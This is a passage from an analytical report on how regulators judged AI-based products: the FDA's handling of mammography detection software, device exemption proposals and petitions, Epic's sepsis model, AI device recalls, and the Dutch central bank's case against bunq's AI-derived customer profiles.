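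Not everyone accepted these findings, according to AuntMinnie's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*. The study was observational, the facilities were new to the software, and R2 had updated it since 2002. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* reports that another researcher, Gromet, reviewed 231,221 mammograms and found that the software improved a single reader's sensitivity with only a small increase in call-backs. But a 2011 study by Fenton's team again found lower specificity and no gain in sensitivity, according to a later review, *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

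Lehman and colleagues tried to answer the criticisms with 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, read by 271 radiologists. The radiologists used the software for about four fifths of the mammograms. Sensitivity was 85.3% with it and 87.3% without, specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference, so inexperience does not explain the result. The 107 radiologists who had read mammograms both ways found 83.3% of the cancers with the software and 89.6% without it. The researchers advised caution about this finding because it came from a subgroup. They also could not rule out that clinics had used the software on harder cases.

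Neither study found a clear benefit from the software. Fenton's team found many more false alarms with it, while Lehman's found no difference. The radiologists in Lehman's later study may have learned to ignore the software's marks, which would explain why both the harm and any benefit disappeared.

### An illustration with 10,000 women

A small drop in specificity can have a larger effect than it seems, because nearly all the women in a screening programme are healthy. The following example uses rounded percentages from Fenton's study. Suppose that 10,000 women have a mammogram and 50 of them have cancer.

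| | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 90% | 87% |
| Healthy women called back | 995 | about 1,294 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 84% |
| Cancers found | 40 | 42 |
| Share of called-back women who have cancer | 3.9% | 3.1% |

The software leads to about 300 more women being called back in error and, at best, two more cancers found. That is about 150 needless call-backs for each extra cancer, close to the Fenton team's estimate of 157. If the rise in sensitivity was due to chance, the extra call-backs did not lead to any more cancers being found.

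The evidence behind the approvals had suggested a much better trade-off. By the FDA's figures for ImageChecker, detection would rise from 80% to 88%, finding four more cancers in the same group. The half-point rise in the Second Look study would mean about 50 more women sent for further tests.

### What changed and what did not

The FDA gradually asked for better evidence. In March 2008 it convened its advisory panel to discuss how companies should test such devices and what the agency needed to know (FDA, 2008). It published its guidance on detection software on 3 July 2012 (FDA, 2012), sixteen years after the workshop meant to start the work. The current rule, set out in the FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020), requires a company to show that its software "improves reader performance in the intended use population". A forecast like the one for Second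 Look would probably no longer be enough, but a reader study can still satisfy the rule, which does not require results from ordinary clinics.

The same order moved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms from class III to class II, a lower-risk class, effective 21 February 2020. American law puts devices into three classes, and a new type of device starts in class III, where the manufacturer must obtain full approval. Companies now use the *510(k)* route, in which the FDA clears a device if it is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market and meets the special requirements for its type. RAPS's *FDA classifies three radiology devices into class* reports that the FDA had argued that similar software for other uses was already in class II and appeared just as safe. Carey's *FDA issues final order reclassifying radiological CAD software* reports that a later order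 also moved software that combines detection with diagnosis to class II.

Lowering the class was not necessarily a mistake, since the class II rules require stronger evidence on reader performance than the FDA accepted in 2002. The FDA's reasons for not requiring follow-up are harder to defend. When a commenter on the proposal asked it to require data on how the software performed after sale, the FDA refused, saying it had not required such studies in nearly 20 years and had seen no signals that they were necessary. By then Fenton's first study had been in print for almost 13 years and Lehman's for more than four. The agency also cited the absence of device reports over ten years. Similar arguments later accompanied a 2021 proposal and a 2026 petition to exempt some AI devices from review.

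The statement about past studies also does not fit well with the FDA's own records. *P970058 S003*, an entry in a copy of the agency's database, shows that the FDA approved the protocol for a post-approval study of ImageChecker on 10 February 1999. The entry does not record what the study found or whether R2 completed it. The FDA may have considered the study too old to count when it wrote the 2020 order. If the study had measured call-backs in ordinary clinics, the FDA could have learned about the problem years before Fenton's team published.

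Imaging Technology News (2015) reported that when Lehman's study came out, Fenton wrote an editorial arguing that Medicare should stop covering the software. In 2017, after Medicare had been paying for the software for about 15 years, new billing codes included it in the price of the mammogram and ended the separate fee. This removed the financial reward for using it but involved no finding about whether it worked.

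### The defence of the approval

The defenders' best argument is that the FDA approved the software for a second look. A radiologist who reads the film properly first and then checks the marks can only add findings, so software used this way should not cause anyone to miss a cancer. The FDA made this point in its 2002 summary about Second Look when used as labelled. On this view, any loss of sensitivity in Lehman's subgroup came from how radiologists used the software or from differences between the patients.

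Some evidence suggests that radiologists' behaviour did change. Lehman and colleagues cite a large reader study in which radiologists were less likely to judge a visible lesion abnormal if the software had left it unmarked. They had apparently started to treat the absence of a mark as reassurance, although the approved use gave them no reason to. This explanation is plausible but only partly excuses the FDA, because Krieger had warned about complacency in 1996 and a label cannot stop a radiologist with a hundred films to read from relying on the marks. In March 2017 the FDA itself went beyond the second look by approving iCAD's PowerLook software for use during the reading (FDA, *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data*, 2017).

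A randomised English trial also supports the defence. In many European programmes two radiologists read every mammogram, and the trial compared this with one radiologist using the software. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) concluded that one radiologist with the software could be an alternative to two. Since two readers generally find more cancers than one, this suggests that the software helped a single reader under trial conditions. However, Lehman and colleagues note that a 2008 review of ten studies found significantly more call-backs with the software and no significant gain in detection.

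The 1998 approval is best classed as a decision that later evidence contradicted, not as an agency error, because the large studies did not exist when the FDA decided and its panel had no objection. There is a stronger case that the FDA erred afterward. It accepted the same kind of evidence again in 2002, and in 2020 it wrote as though the later studies had not raised any concern.

### Newer AI and the trials behind it

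Second Look's developers specified much of what it looked for, such as groups of bright spots within 3 millimetres of one another. The newer systems use *deep learning*, in which neural networks with many layers learn which patterns matter from large collections of images. This is partly a difference of scale, since ImageChecker also had a neural network. The larger change is that many of the new systems give the whole examination a risk score, which a clinic can use to decide how many radiologists should read it.

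Researchers have also tested mammography AI systems in randomised trials within working screening programmes. The largest body of evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that assigned women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to reading with the AI system Transpara. In the AI group, one radiologist read examinations that Transpara scored from 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. The radiologists could also see the system's findings.

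An early analysis of 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. False positives were 1.5% in both groups, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review. A later analysis found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, a 29% increase, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper by an expert panel, adds that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The older software, by contrast, mainly added ductal carcinoma in situ.

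MASAI also measured *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screenings. Interval cancers are a better test than the number of cancers found at screening, because finding more harmless cancers doesn't reduce their number. The AI group had 12% fewer. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to show that AI was no worse, and on that question the result is reassuring. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, added AI as an independent third reader. The two radiologists did not see its results during their first reading, so it could not make them complacent at that stage. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that three readers did better than two.

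This is much better evidence than the FDA had in 1998, and it supports the claim that the newer systems can help in practice. It is less certain how far the evidence applies to the United States. In MASAI, AI replaced some second readings, but most American mammograms have only one reader. Swedish radiologists called back about 2% of women, compared with about 9% in Lehman's American data, so an AI system could affect the number of false alarms quite differently in the United States.

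Companies also still use selected sets of images in their applications. CureMetrix's cmTriage, which puts suspicious mammograms at the top of the radiologist's list, was tested on 1,255 examinations, 400 of which showed cancer, according to the consultancy Innolitics. A set like this can give a fair estimate of how often the program itself is right if its cancers are typical, but it provides little evidence of how radiologists will behave when almost every flagged examination is normal. The European Society of Breast Imaging's *ESR Essentials* recommendations report that AI systems did better than radiologists in reader studies but about as well as radiologists on the records of women screened consecutively.

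The same problem can recur when software is updated. Diagnostic Imaging's *New version R2 Technology's CAD system clears FDA* reported that R2 tested a new version of ImageChecker on data from the trials behind the 1998 approval. Any weakness in that data therefore also affected the evidence for the new version. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 of an AI model on the same mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%, so there was no improvement on the cancers that radiologists most need help with. A test using only cancers found at screening would have shown a clear gain.

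## Missing reports and missing reviews taken as signs of safety

In 2020 the FDA declined to require follow-up studies of mammography software, partly because ten years had passed without device reports. This is *inferring safety from silence*, or treating a lack of complaints as evidence that a product is safe. The inference works when injured people notice the injury, recognise its cause and tell the regulator. It works badly for diagnostic software, because a patient whose scan a program misread may not learn of the mistake for months, and may never learn that a program was involved.

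Less than a year later, the same reasoning nearly removed a large group of AI products from review.

### A proposal based on a count

On 15 January 2021, five days before the end of President Trump's first term, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the FDA, proposed to exempt 83 class II device types and one unclassified type from 510(k) review. The exemption would have let manufacturers sell new products of those types without FDA clearance. At least ten of the types were imaging software, including programs that search chest scans for disease, assess lesions that might be cancer, find fractures and move urgent scans to the front of the queue.

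The background was the pandemic. In 2020 the FDA had relaxed its requirements for many devices, and the President had told agencies to consider making such changes permanent. HHS's *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* sets out how the department chose the types:

1. It listed 184 device types that the FDA's pandemic policies covered and that normally needed 510(k) review.
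2. It looked up each type in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of reports about malfunctions, injuries and deaths, for the ten years to November 2020.
3. It set aside 74 types with 120 or more reports, which left 110.
4. Of the class II types that remained, it proposed to exempt those with no reported deaths. For 33 of them the database contained no reports of any kind.

The department had some reasonable aims. It estimated that preparing a 510(k) application costs between $100,000 and $4 million, and argued that the expense keeps new companies out and delays products that patients could use. Congress had also told it to look for unnecessary reviews at least once every five years. But these reasons support exempting only device types that do not need review, and the department relied on the count alone to identify those types.

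### What a count of zero can show

Suppose hospitals use a program 1,000 times, it contributes to harm in 1 of every 500 uses, and 5% of those harms lead to a report. On average, two patients are harmed and 0.1 reports are filed. Each use has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a report, so the chance that 1,000 uses produce none is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%. The table gives the same calculation for heavier use.

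| Uses | Patients harmed | Expected reports | Chance of no reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 1 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 200 | 10 | under 0.01% |

When few harms are reported, a lack of reports can be weak evidence that a program is safe. Suppose a program is equally likely to be harmless or to harm 1 patient in 500, and 5% of harms are reported. After 1,000 uses with no reports, the chance that it is harmless rises only from 50% to about 52%. After 100,000 uses, the same lack of reports would be strong evidence that it is harmless.

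A lack of harm reports is informative only if the regulator knows roughly how often people use the product and how often they report harm when it occurs, and the FDA knows neither. HHS based its proposal on these reports, although it quoted the FDA's warning that nobody can work out how common an event is from them alone.

The 5% in the example may be too high for imaging software. The product code that covers mammography software had only one report in ten years, although Fenton's team had linked the software to many needless call-backs. Radiologists and patients see false alarms as a normal part of screening and have no particular reason to report them. Some of the other types of software were also very new. The FDA authorised the first program for prioritising urgent scans only in 2018, so there could have been no reports about such software for most of the ten years searched.

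### The withdrawal

HHS and the FDA withdrew the proposal on 16 April 2021. The FDA's *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* (2021) gives their reasons, which cover many kinds of errors an agency can make.

The main fault was that the department had relied entirely on the tally, which left out recalls and gave little information about whether a device worked. The law requires the department to consider effectiveness as well as safety. For 50 of the types, it had considered only whether anyone had reported a death. One of them had no death reports but 52 reports of injury and 13 of malfunction. Even types with no reported deaths may have had some, because the person who files a report chooses its category and may have put a death under "other".

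Since 1998 the FDA had used four criteria to decide whether to exempt a type of device:

- The type has no significant history of false claims or of risks that come from the device itself.
- The characteristics it needs in order to work safely are well established.
- Users would readily detect a change that affected safety before it caused harm, or the change would not materially increase the risk.
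- Changes would be unlikely to move the device into a different class.

The department had considered none of these. The third is especially a problem for AI software, because a new version can look identical to the old one on screen while making different mistakes.

The proposal also contained legal and clerical errors. HHS cited an exemption power that applies only to class II devices, so the power could not cover the unclassified type, an apparatus for testing balance. The list of exemptions had two entries for a device that oxygenates a patient's blood for more than six hours, each with a wrong product code, and HHS had given the correct code to a type of needle. Some commenters could not tell which devices the department meant to exempt. At one point HHS justified the exemptions by a lack of "non-death-related" reports, the opposite of what it had found.

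HHS and the FDA found no evidence that the department had consulted or even notified the FDA. The statute makes the health secretary responsible for carrying out device law through the FDA Commissioner. People who regularly handled these products would have spotted the wrong codes, and staff at the FDA's device centre did so once the proposal was public. The department also received dozens of inquiries. According to RAPS, medical device and digital health companies largely opposed the exemptions, even though they stood to save money. Their opposition is weaker evidence against the exemptions than it seems because, as HHS had pointed out, established companies can benefit from a requirement that slows down new competitors.

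The withdrawal corrected an error, though it may also have reflected a change of policy. The withdrawal notice admits that the proposal was wrong on the law and on facts available at the time. This admission came from a new leadership. The new White House had frozen pending regulations on 20 January (Morgan Lewis, 2021), and the new health secretary, Xavier Becerra, signed the withdrawal. The admission is still strong, because anyone can check most of the faults against the proposal itself. It is much less certain that the old leadership would have corrected the error. The law gave the department 120 days to make a final decision, and the people who had written the proposal without the FDA might have gone ahead with it.

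The proposed exemptions never took effect, so the error did not wrongly exempt any AI software. The same notice had immediately exempted seven types of medical glove. The FDA moved to reverse those exemptions too, arguing that only a limited number of companies could have relied on them in the meantime, according to RAPS.

### The petition of 2025

Four years later, Harrison.ai, an Australian company that sells AI for reading scans, made a better argument for exempting imaging software. On 22 October 2025 it petitioned the FDA for a partial exemption covering software that detects possible disease, helps to diagnose it or prioritises urgent scans. All six product codes in the petition had been on the 2021 list.

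Under Harrison.ai's proposal, a manufacturer could skip review only if it had at least one earlier clearance for similar software, and it would have to monitor its products after sale, publish information about them and train users (FDA, 2025). The existing technical requirements for each type of software would remain. According to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, Harrison.ai argued that the requirements for detection and diagnosis software were already largely the same, so a company that had met them for one product could be expected to meet them for another.

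If the FDA does not respond to such a petition within 180 days of receiving it, the law treats the petition as granted. Counting from the day Harrison.ai filed, the deadline would have been 20 April 2026. The FDA could therefore have exempted the software by not responding, without any official deciding it was safe.

The FDA denied the petition on 1 April 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* lists concerns about variable performance, false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* gives the fullest account of the reasoning.

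The FDA rejected the assumption that a manufacturer with one cleared product can be trusted to develop the next one properly. It had looked at every 510(k) application filed over several years under one product code for this kind of software. Reviewers had put each application on hold, always partly because of problems with performance testing, and many came from companies that already had a clearance for similar software. The agency also considered detection and diagnosis too different to be interchangeable, since a program that marks suspicious areas needs different tests from one that scores an area chosen by a radiologist.

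The FDA also objected to the petition's claim that radiologists would readily detect changes in the software by looking at the images or through routine testing. It said that a doctor often does not know the true diagnosis when the program gives its result. In breast screening, for example, a physician may need a biopsy to find out whether the program's warning was right. This difficulty explains why the FDA receives so few reports about such software, and it weakens any plan that relies on users to detect problems after sale. The petition also let each manufacturer judge the risk of its own product and design its monitoring to match, without giving the FDA a way to evaluate the plan.

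Harrison.ai's reply, *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, interpreted the figure on holds differently. It argued that if the FDA places every application on hold, including those from experienced companies, the agency may be asking for the wrong evidence. It said that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States, far less than elsewhere, and that patients wait while useful tools are delayed. It added that manufacturers remove functions from products in response to the FDA's questions, and that the agency does not systematically track this. Neither these losses nor the patent claims that careful lawyers may have dropped under the 2024 inventorship guidance appear in any record of refusals.

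The figure on holds can't settle the dispute by itself, because it doesn't show how many of the held applications had real software faults and how many needed only better paperwork. But the petition depended on the claim that an earlier clearance shows competence, and the holds count against that claim either way, since companies that had been through the process still did not submit what the reviewers wanted. Most commenters opposed the petition. The American College of Radiology reported that radiologists who sent it their views expected most manufacturers to comply in good faith but were still cautious. The denial is best classed as a disputed decision in which the FDA has the stronger case. After the denial, the company announced in November 2026 that the FDA had given its report-drafting software a breakthrough designation, which brings closer contact with reviewers but doesn't authorise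 a sale (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026)).

### Approving changes in advance

The FDA pointed Harrison.ai to *predetermined change control plans* as an alternative. Ordinarily, a manufacturer that significantly changes a cleared device has to apply again. With a plan, it describes future changes in its first application, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the product. Updates covered by the plan then need no new application, but other significant changes still do (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

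According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, such a plan contains the planned changes, the method for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their effects. The FDA held a webinar on its final guidance in January 2025 and issued the current version in August.

In an invented example, a company has clearance for a program that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays with 90% sensitivity and 92% specificity. Its plan allows retraining every six months on images from new makes of scanner. Before each release, the company must test the new version on 2,000 X-rays never used for training. Sensitivity must be at least 90% and specificity at least 91%.

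In March the retrained version scores 92% on both sensitivity and specificity, so the company releases it, records the results and updates the label. In September the next version scores 95% on sensitivity and 88% on specificity. It finds more collapsed lungs but fails the specificity limit, so the company can't release it under the plan. The following year the company wants to add rib fracture detection, which the plan doesn't cover, so it needs a new 510(k).

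The FDA decides in advance what evidence will be enough for each update. This is much better than waiting for reports of harm, because the company has to run a test that the software can fail. But a test on stored images does not measure how radiologists respond to the program, and the same weakness affected the early mammography software.

The plans also do not let Harrison.ai add new findings to a cleared product without a new application, as it wanted. The company welcomed the suggestion but said that plans as currently run do not solve the evidence problem for tools that look for many diseases at once. Even so, the FDA has started to build the plans into its device classes. According to PRIA's *FDA Eases Path for AI Radiology Tools* (2026), an order effective in June 2026 created a class for image-measuring software with such a plan, and the label must include the version history.

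### A sepsis model that nobody reviewed

Some products never reach the FDA. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic patient records, released a model that uses a hospital's own data to calculate a patient's risk of *sepsis*, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so the model alerts staff when the risk score is high. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it without FDA clearance.

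The first large independent test came in June 2021, when a University of Michigan team published a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* of 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At the alert level the hospital used, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. About one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. The model identified only 183 of the sepsis patients whose doctors had been slow to give antibiotics.

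Such a model is often judged by its *area under the curve*, the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. A coin toss would achieve 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across several other independent tests, so a model that is useful in one hospital can be no better than chance in another.

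One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the model's predictions partly reflected what the doctor already suspected. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) mention this problem in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* and test the replacement that Epic released in 2022 across 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems.

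The new version was better at every site, with areas under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. It still raised many false alarms. When the researchers set the alert level to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The score needed to catch 60% was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss far more cases than it expected. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model locally.

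In August 2025, four years after publication of the Michigan study's poor results, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version. No regulator had cleared the product, so none had a clearance to withdraw. Each hospital had to discover the problem and decide what to do about it.

### The rules for decision support

Whether the FDA should have reviewed the model depends on a 2016 statute, the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed some software for doctors from the definition of a medical device. To be exempt, software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from medical information, support a health professional's decision, and let the professional check the basis of a recommendation without relying mainly on the software.

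The FDA did not publish final guidance on these conditions until September 2022, and it read them narrowly. Software that gives a risk score for a particular disease was generally still a device, and so was software that raises an alarm about a life-threatening condition, with sepsis named as an example. The agency does not appear to have taken any public action against Epic afterwards. Its inaction before the guidance is hard to call an error, because the boundary of the new exclusion was unsettled. It is harder to defend once the FDA had stated its position and the Michigan results were available.

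In January 2026 the FDA replaced the guidance with a looser version. Among other changes, it said it did not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Under the earlier guidance, giving a single specific answer could by itself make the software a device. A sepsis alarm still fits the exclusion poorly, because a nurse who must act within minutes has little time to check how the program reached its score.

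This looks like a policy change. The 2022 reading was open to dispute because the statute refers to "recommendations" and doesn't make clear whether one is enough. Software companies had argued that the FDA was claiming more power than Congress had left it, and no court settled the point. In 2026 the agency did not declare its earlier reading wrong, and a promise not to enforce a rule doesn't change what the rule means. The revision also came under new leadership that wanted lighter regulation of digital health. The 2022 guidance is therefore a disputed decision, and its partial withdrawal doesn't show that it was mistaken.

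The looser policy will also reduce the evidence available for judging it. If the FDA does not apply the device rules to a product, it receives no application and is unlikely to receive malfunction reports from the manufacturer. A later search of MAUDE would find no reports for that product, just as HHS found none for many device types in 2021.

### Injury reports

The FDA had authorised about 1,600 AI-based devices by September 2026 (Mesko, *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Reuters investigated what happened to such devices after authorisation (*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, carried in Tuoi Tre News, 2026).

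TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. During its first three years or so on the market, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. In 2021 Acclarent, the company that sold it, announced that it had added a machine-learning algorithm. By November 2025 the FDA had received at least 100 further reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people had reportedly been injured. Two patients who had strokes after damage to a major artery have sued, alleging that the AI contributed. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, says there is no credible evidence of a causal link.

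Treating these reports as proof of harm would be the opposite mistake to the one HHS made in 2021. Reports rose from 8 to at least 100, but those figures don't account for how many more operations used the system. Lawsuits and publicity can also prompt people to file reports, and the FDA sometimes receives several about one incident. Still, a report gives investigators a named device and an event to look into, which they lack when nobody files one. At least 16 reports alleged that Medtronic heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. The company reviewed all of them and concluded that its device had missed one.

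Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices, roughly one for each of the 1,357 products then listed. Only 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. That count probably understates how often software was at fault, because a surgeon who sees a wrong position on a screen may be unable to tell whether the algorithm, a sensor or the setup caused it.

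The FDA also has fewer staff to follow up. Current and former staff told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one specialist unit had been laid off or left in early 2025, and that some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled. The health department said it was applying the same standards as before and continuing to recruit.

### Recalls

A recall is better evidence than a report because it means somebody has concluded that the product has a problem. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records and found that 60 of the devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, which accounted for 109 recalls.

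Of the recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about double the figure for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. Some of this could be because the products are new, since a device cleared in 2023 has had no time for a late recall. But Lee and colleagues also calculated how many devices would remain free of recalls over time, using a method that allows for short follow-up. About 3.4% had a recall in the first year, 3.1% in the next two years together and 1.7% in the two after that. Recalls were therefore concentrated soon after clearance, though most devices had none.

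Devices without a reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after the researchers adjusted for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance. That suggests the FDA could have predicted some of the recalls from evidence missing at the time of clearance. The health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026) found a weaker link in a sample of 903 devices, of which 43 had been recalled. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had a recall hazard 1.39 times as high as other devices, with a plausible range from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are also compatible with no effect.

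Recall counts can mislead just as report counts can. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in the Lee study but had 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Another explanation is that their products are used in more hospitals, so more people can find a fault, and that larger companies have staff who handle complaints. A small company's device may have a clean record because hardly anyone uses it.

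Lee and colleagues propose prospective testing before clearance, or clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. The FDA never cleared the original Epic model, but an expiring clearance would have lapsed unless Epic had supplied results from working hospitals. Expiring clearances would also cost small manufacturers more, and the FDA would need enough reviewers to read the data before each deadline.

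## Financial regulators and AI methods they did not know how to judge

The FDA usually judges a device before it goes on sale and may hear little about it afterwards. Financial supervisors should be better placed to notice their own mistakes, because they can return to the same company year after year, read its customer files and order it to change its practices. But they still have to decide what counts as a sound method, and in their first AI cases companies were using methods that the people who wrote the rules had never seen.

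### A bank that did not ask its customers

Dutch banks must check their customers under the Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing Prevention Act, known as the Wwft. Among other things, a bank has to:

- find out who ultimately owns or controls a business customer;
- establish the purpose and intended nature of the relationship, which roughly means what the customer wants the account for;
- monitor the account to see that payments fit what the bank knows about the customer, and look into the source of the money where necessary;
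- have systems for recognising *politically exposed persons*, such as ministers, whose position makes bribery more likely.

The online bank bunq, which handles all its payments through an app, gave each new customer a "regular user profile" instead of asking what the account was for, as Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence* describes. The profile might be a person aged 18 to 60 who makes up to 150 payments a month and holds no more than €10,000. bunq had derived it from customer data with the help of AI, and the vast majority of its customers fitted it. A student who pays rent and buys groceries stays within the limits, but if the same account starts making 400 payments a month, the bank has a reason to investigate.

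The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), examined bunq in November 2018. On 18 July 2019 it issued an instruction, a formal order to follow a particular course of action. DNB held that giving every customer the same profile did not establish what each account was for. It wanted bunq to ask every new customer, according to the Dutch technology magazine Computable.

DNB judged the method instead of the result, mistaking the usual way of meeting a requirement for the requirement itself. Still, a customer's stated purpose gives a bank something specific to compare with later payments, while a profile broad enough to fit almost everyone leaves a careful launderer plenty of room. bunq answered that asking customers questions relies on fraudsters answering honestly. Both sides' objections are sound, so the dispute depended on which method worked better.

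A supervisor could test whether questions or profiles detect more suspicious accounts. Suppose DNB took 500 accounts that banks had already reported as suspicious and checked how many each method would have flagged. If questions flagged 150 and profiles 220, with similar numbers of false alarms, DNB would have no reason to insist on questions. If profiles flagged only 60, DNB would have good evidence for its instruction.

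### What the tribunal decided

bunq objected to the instruction, and DNB rejected the objection in February 2020. A year later the Rotterdam district court ruled for bunq on one point, which concerned how DNB would check that the bank had complied. Both sides appealed to the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for economic regulation, which gave its ruling on 18 October 2022.

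The tribunal held that the law requires a bank to establish the purpose of the relationship but does not prescribe how. Computable reported that DNB could not explain why asking was the only way for a bank to learn which services a business customer wanted. It also could not show that bunq's data analysis was inadequate for checking private customers. bunq could therefore use its profiles to establish the purpose and then monitor payments against them.

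The tribunal upheld other parts of the instruction, finding that bunq had not properly investigated the source of customers' money and had broken the rules on politically exposed persons. Allen & Overy lists only these two breaches. DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) adds a third, the failure to establish customers' ultimate owners, and DNB's later decisions also list the provision on ultimate owners among those for which the instruction was upheld.

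On the day of the ruling, bunq (2022) announced that it had "won a landmark case" over the use of modern technology against money laundering, without mentioning the breaches. It also said that it had taken DNB to court earlier that year, although the Rotterdam court had ruled on the same dispute in February 2021. DNB's statement favored DNB. In it, DNB began with the breaches it had proved and then acknowledged in one sentence that the tribunal had found "insufficient substantiation" for others.

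The tribunal overruled the part of DNB's instruction about customers' purposes, and there is good evidence that this part was an agency error. DNB had wrongly read the provision as prescribing a method, and it lacked proof that bunq's alternative fell short. Neither point depends on anything learned after 2019. New leadership or new aims do not explain the reversal either, since DNB defended the instruction until the tribunal ruled. bunq said that DNB had published a study a month earlier that favoured using machine learning against money laundering. If so, DNB's thinking had begun to change, but it had not withdrawn the instruction.

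Allen & Overy describes bunq's method as acceptable to the tribunal, which means only that a bank may legally use it. The ruling left open whether bunq's profiles were effective at catching launderers.

The correction also extended to two fines that DNB had imposed on bunq in August 2020 for breaches of the same law between 2015 and 2018. DNB had rejected the bank's objection in 2021, but on 14 December 2022, eight weeks after the tribunal's ruling, it partly accepted the objection and reduced the fines. In doing so, DNB officially acknowledged that the original fines were too high, which comes close to admitting an error. The Rotterdam court reduced them further in August 2023.

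### The fine of 2025

DNB later took a different approach to the same kind of system at bunq. According to its decision to impose a new fine, *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete aan bunq B.V* (2025), while the first case was still before the courts, DNB found that bunq had fixed only some of the problems. It gave the bank a last chance in December 2021 and started a new investigation the following spring.

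This time DNB's staff asked for the complete files of 26 customers, including every alert bunq's monitoring system had generated and what employees had done about it. bunq said that its improvements would be visible only in newer files, so DNB added six recent customers and let the bank choose four more. In March 2023 bunq acknowledged that it might accidentally have missed some risk indicators. On 6 May 2025 DNB fined it €2.6 million for inadequate monitoring between January 2021 and May 2022. DNB based the decision on four customers, all of whom bunq had classed as high risk.

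bunq objected in a document of about 130 pages. It argued that DNB had picked unrepresentative files and gone looking for faults, and that a bank is a gatekeeper, not a detective agency. It also said that the two sides had made a deal by telephone on 7 September 2023, under which neither would appeal over the earlier fines and DNB would take no further enforcement action over events before that date. In DNB's *Beslissing op bezwaar* (2025), issued on 14 October, the central bank rejected the whole objection.

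The argument that bunq had a deal for immunity is weak. In its record of the call, DNB mentions only that both sides wanted to look ahead and not appeal. By then DNB had already sent bunq its final findings from the new investigation and said it was considering what to do about them, so if bunq believed it had secured immunity, it had good reason to get that in writing.

The argument about the files is stronger, because four files show little about how the monitoring performs across the bank. But the duty to monitor applies to every customer, so each of the four failures is a breach, and it is sensible to start with customers the bank itself considers risky. DNB was now judging results, asking whether particular alerts had led to a proper investigation. The fine did not require bunq to give up its technology.

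### The Upstart letters

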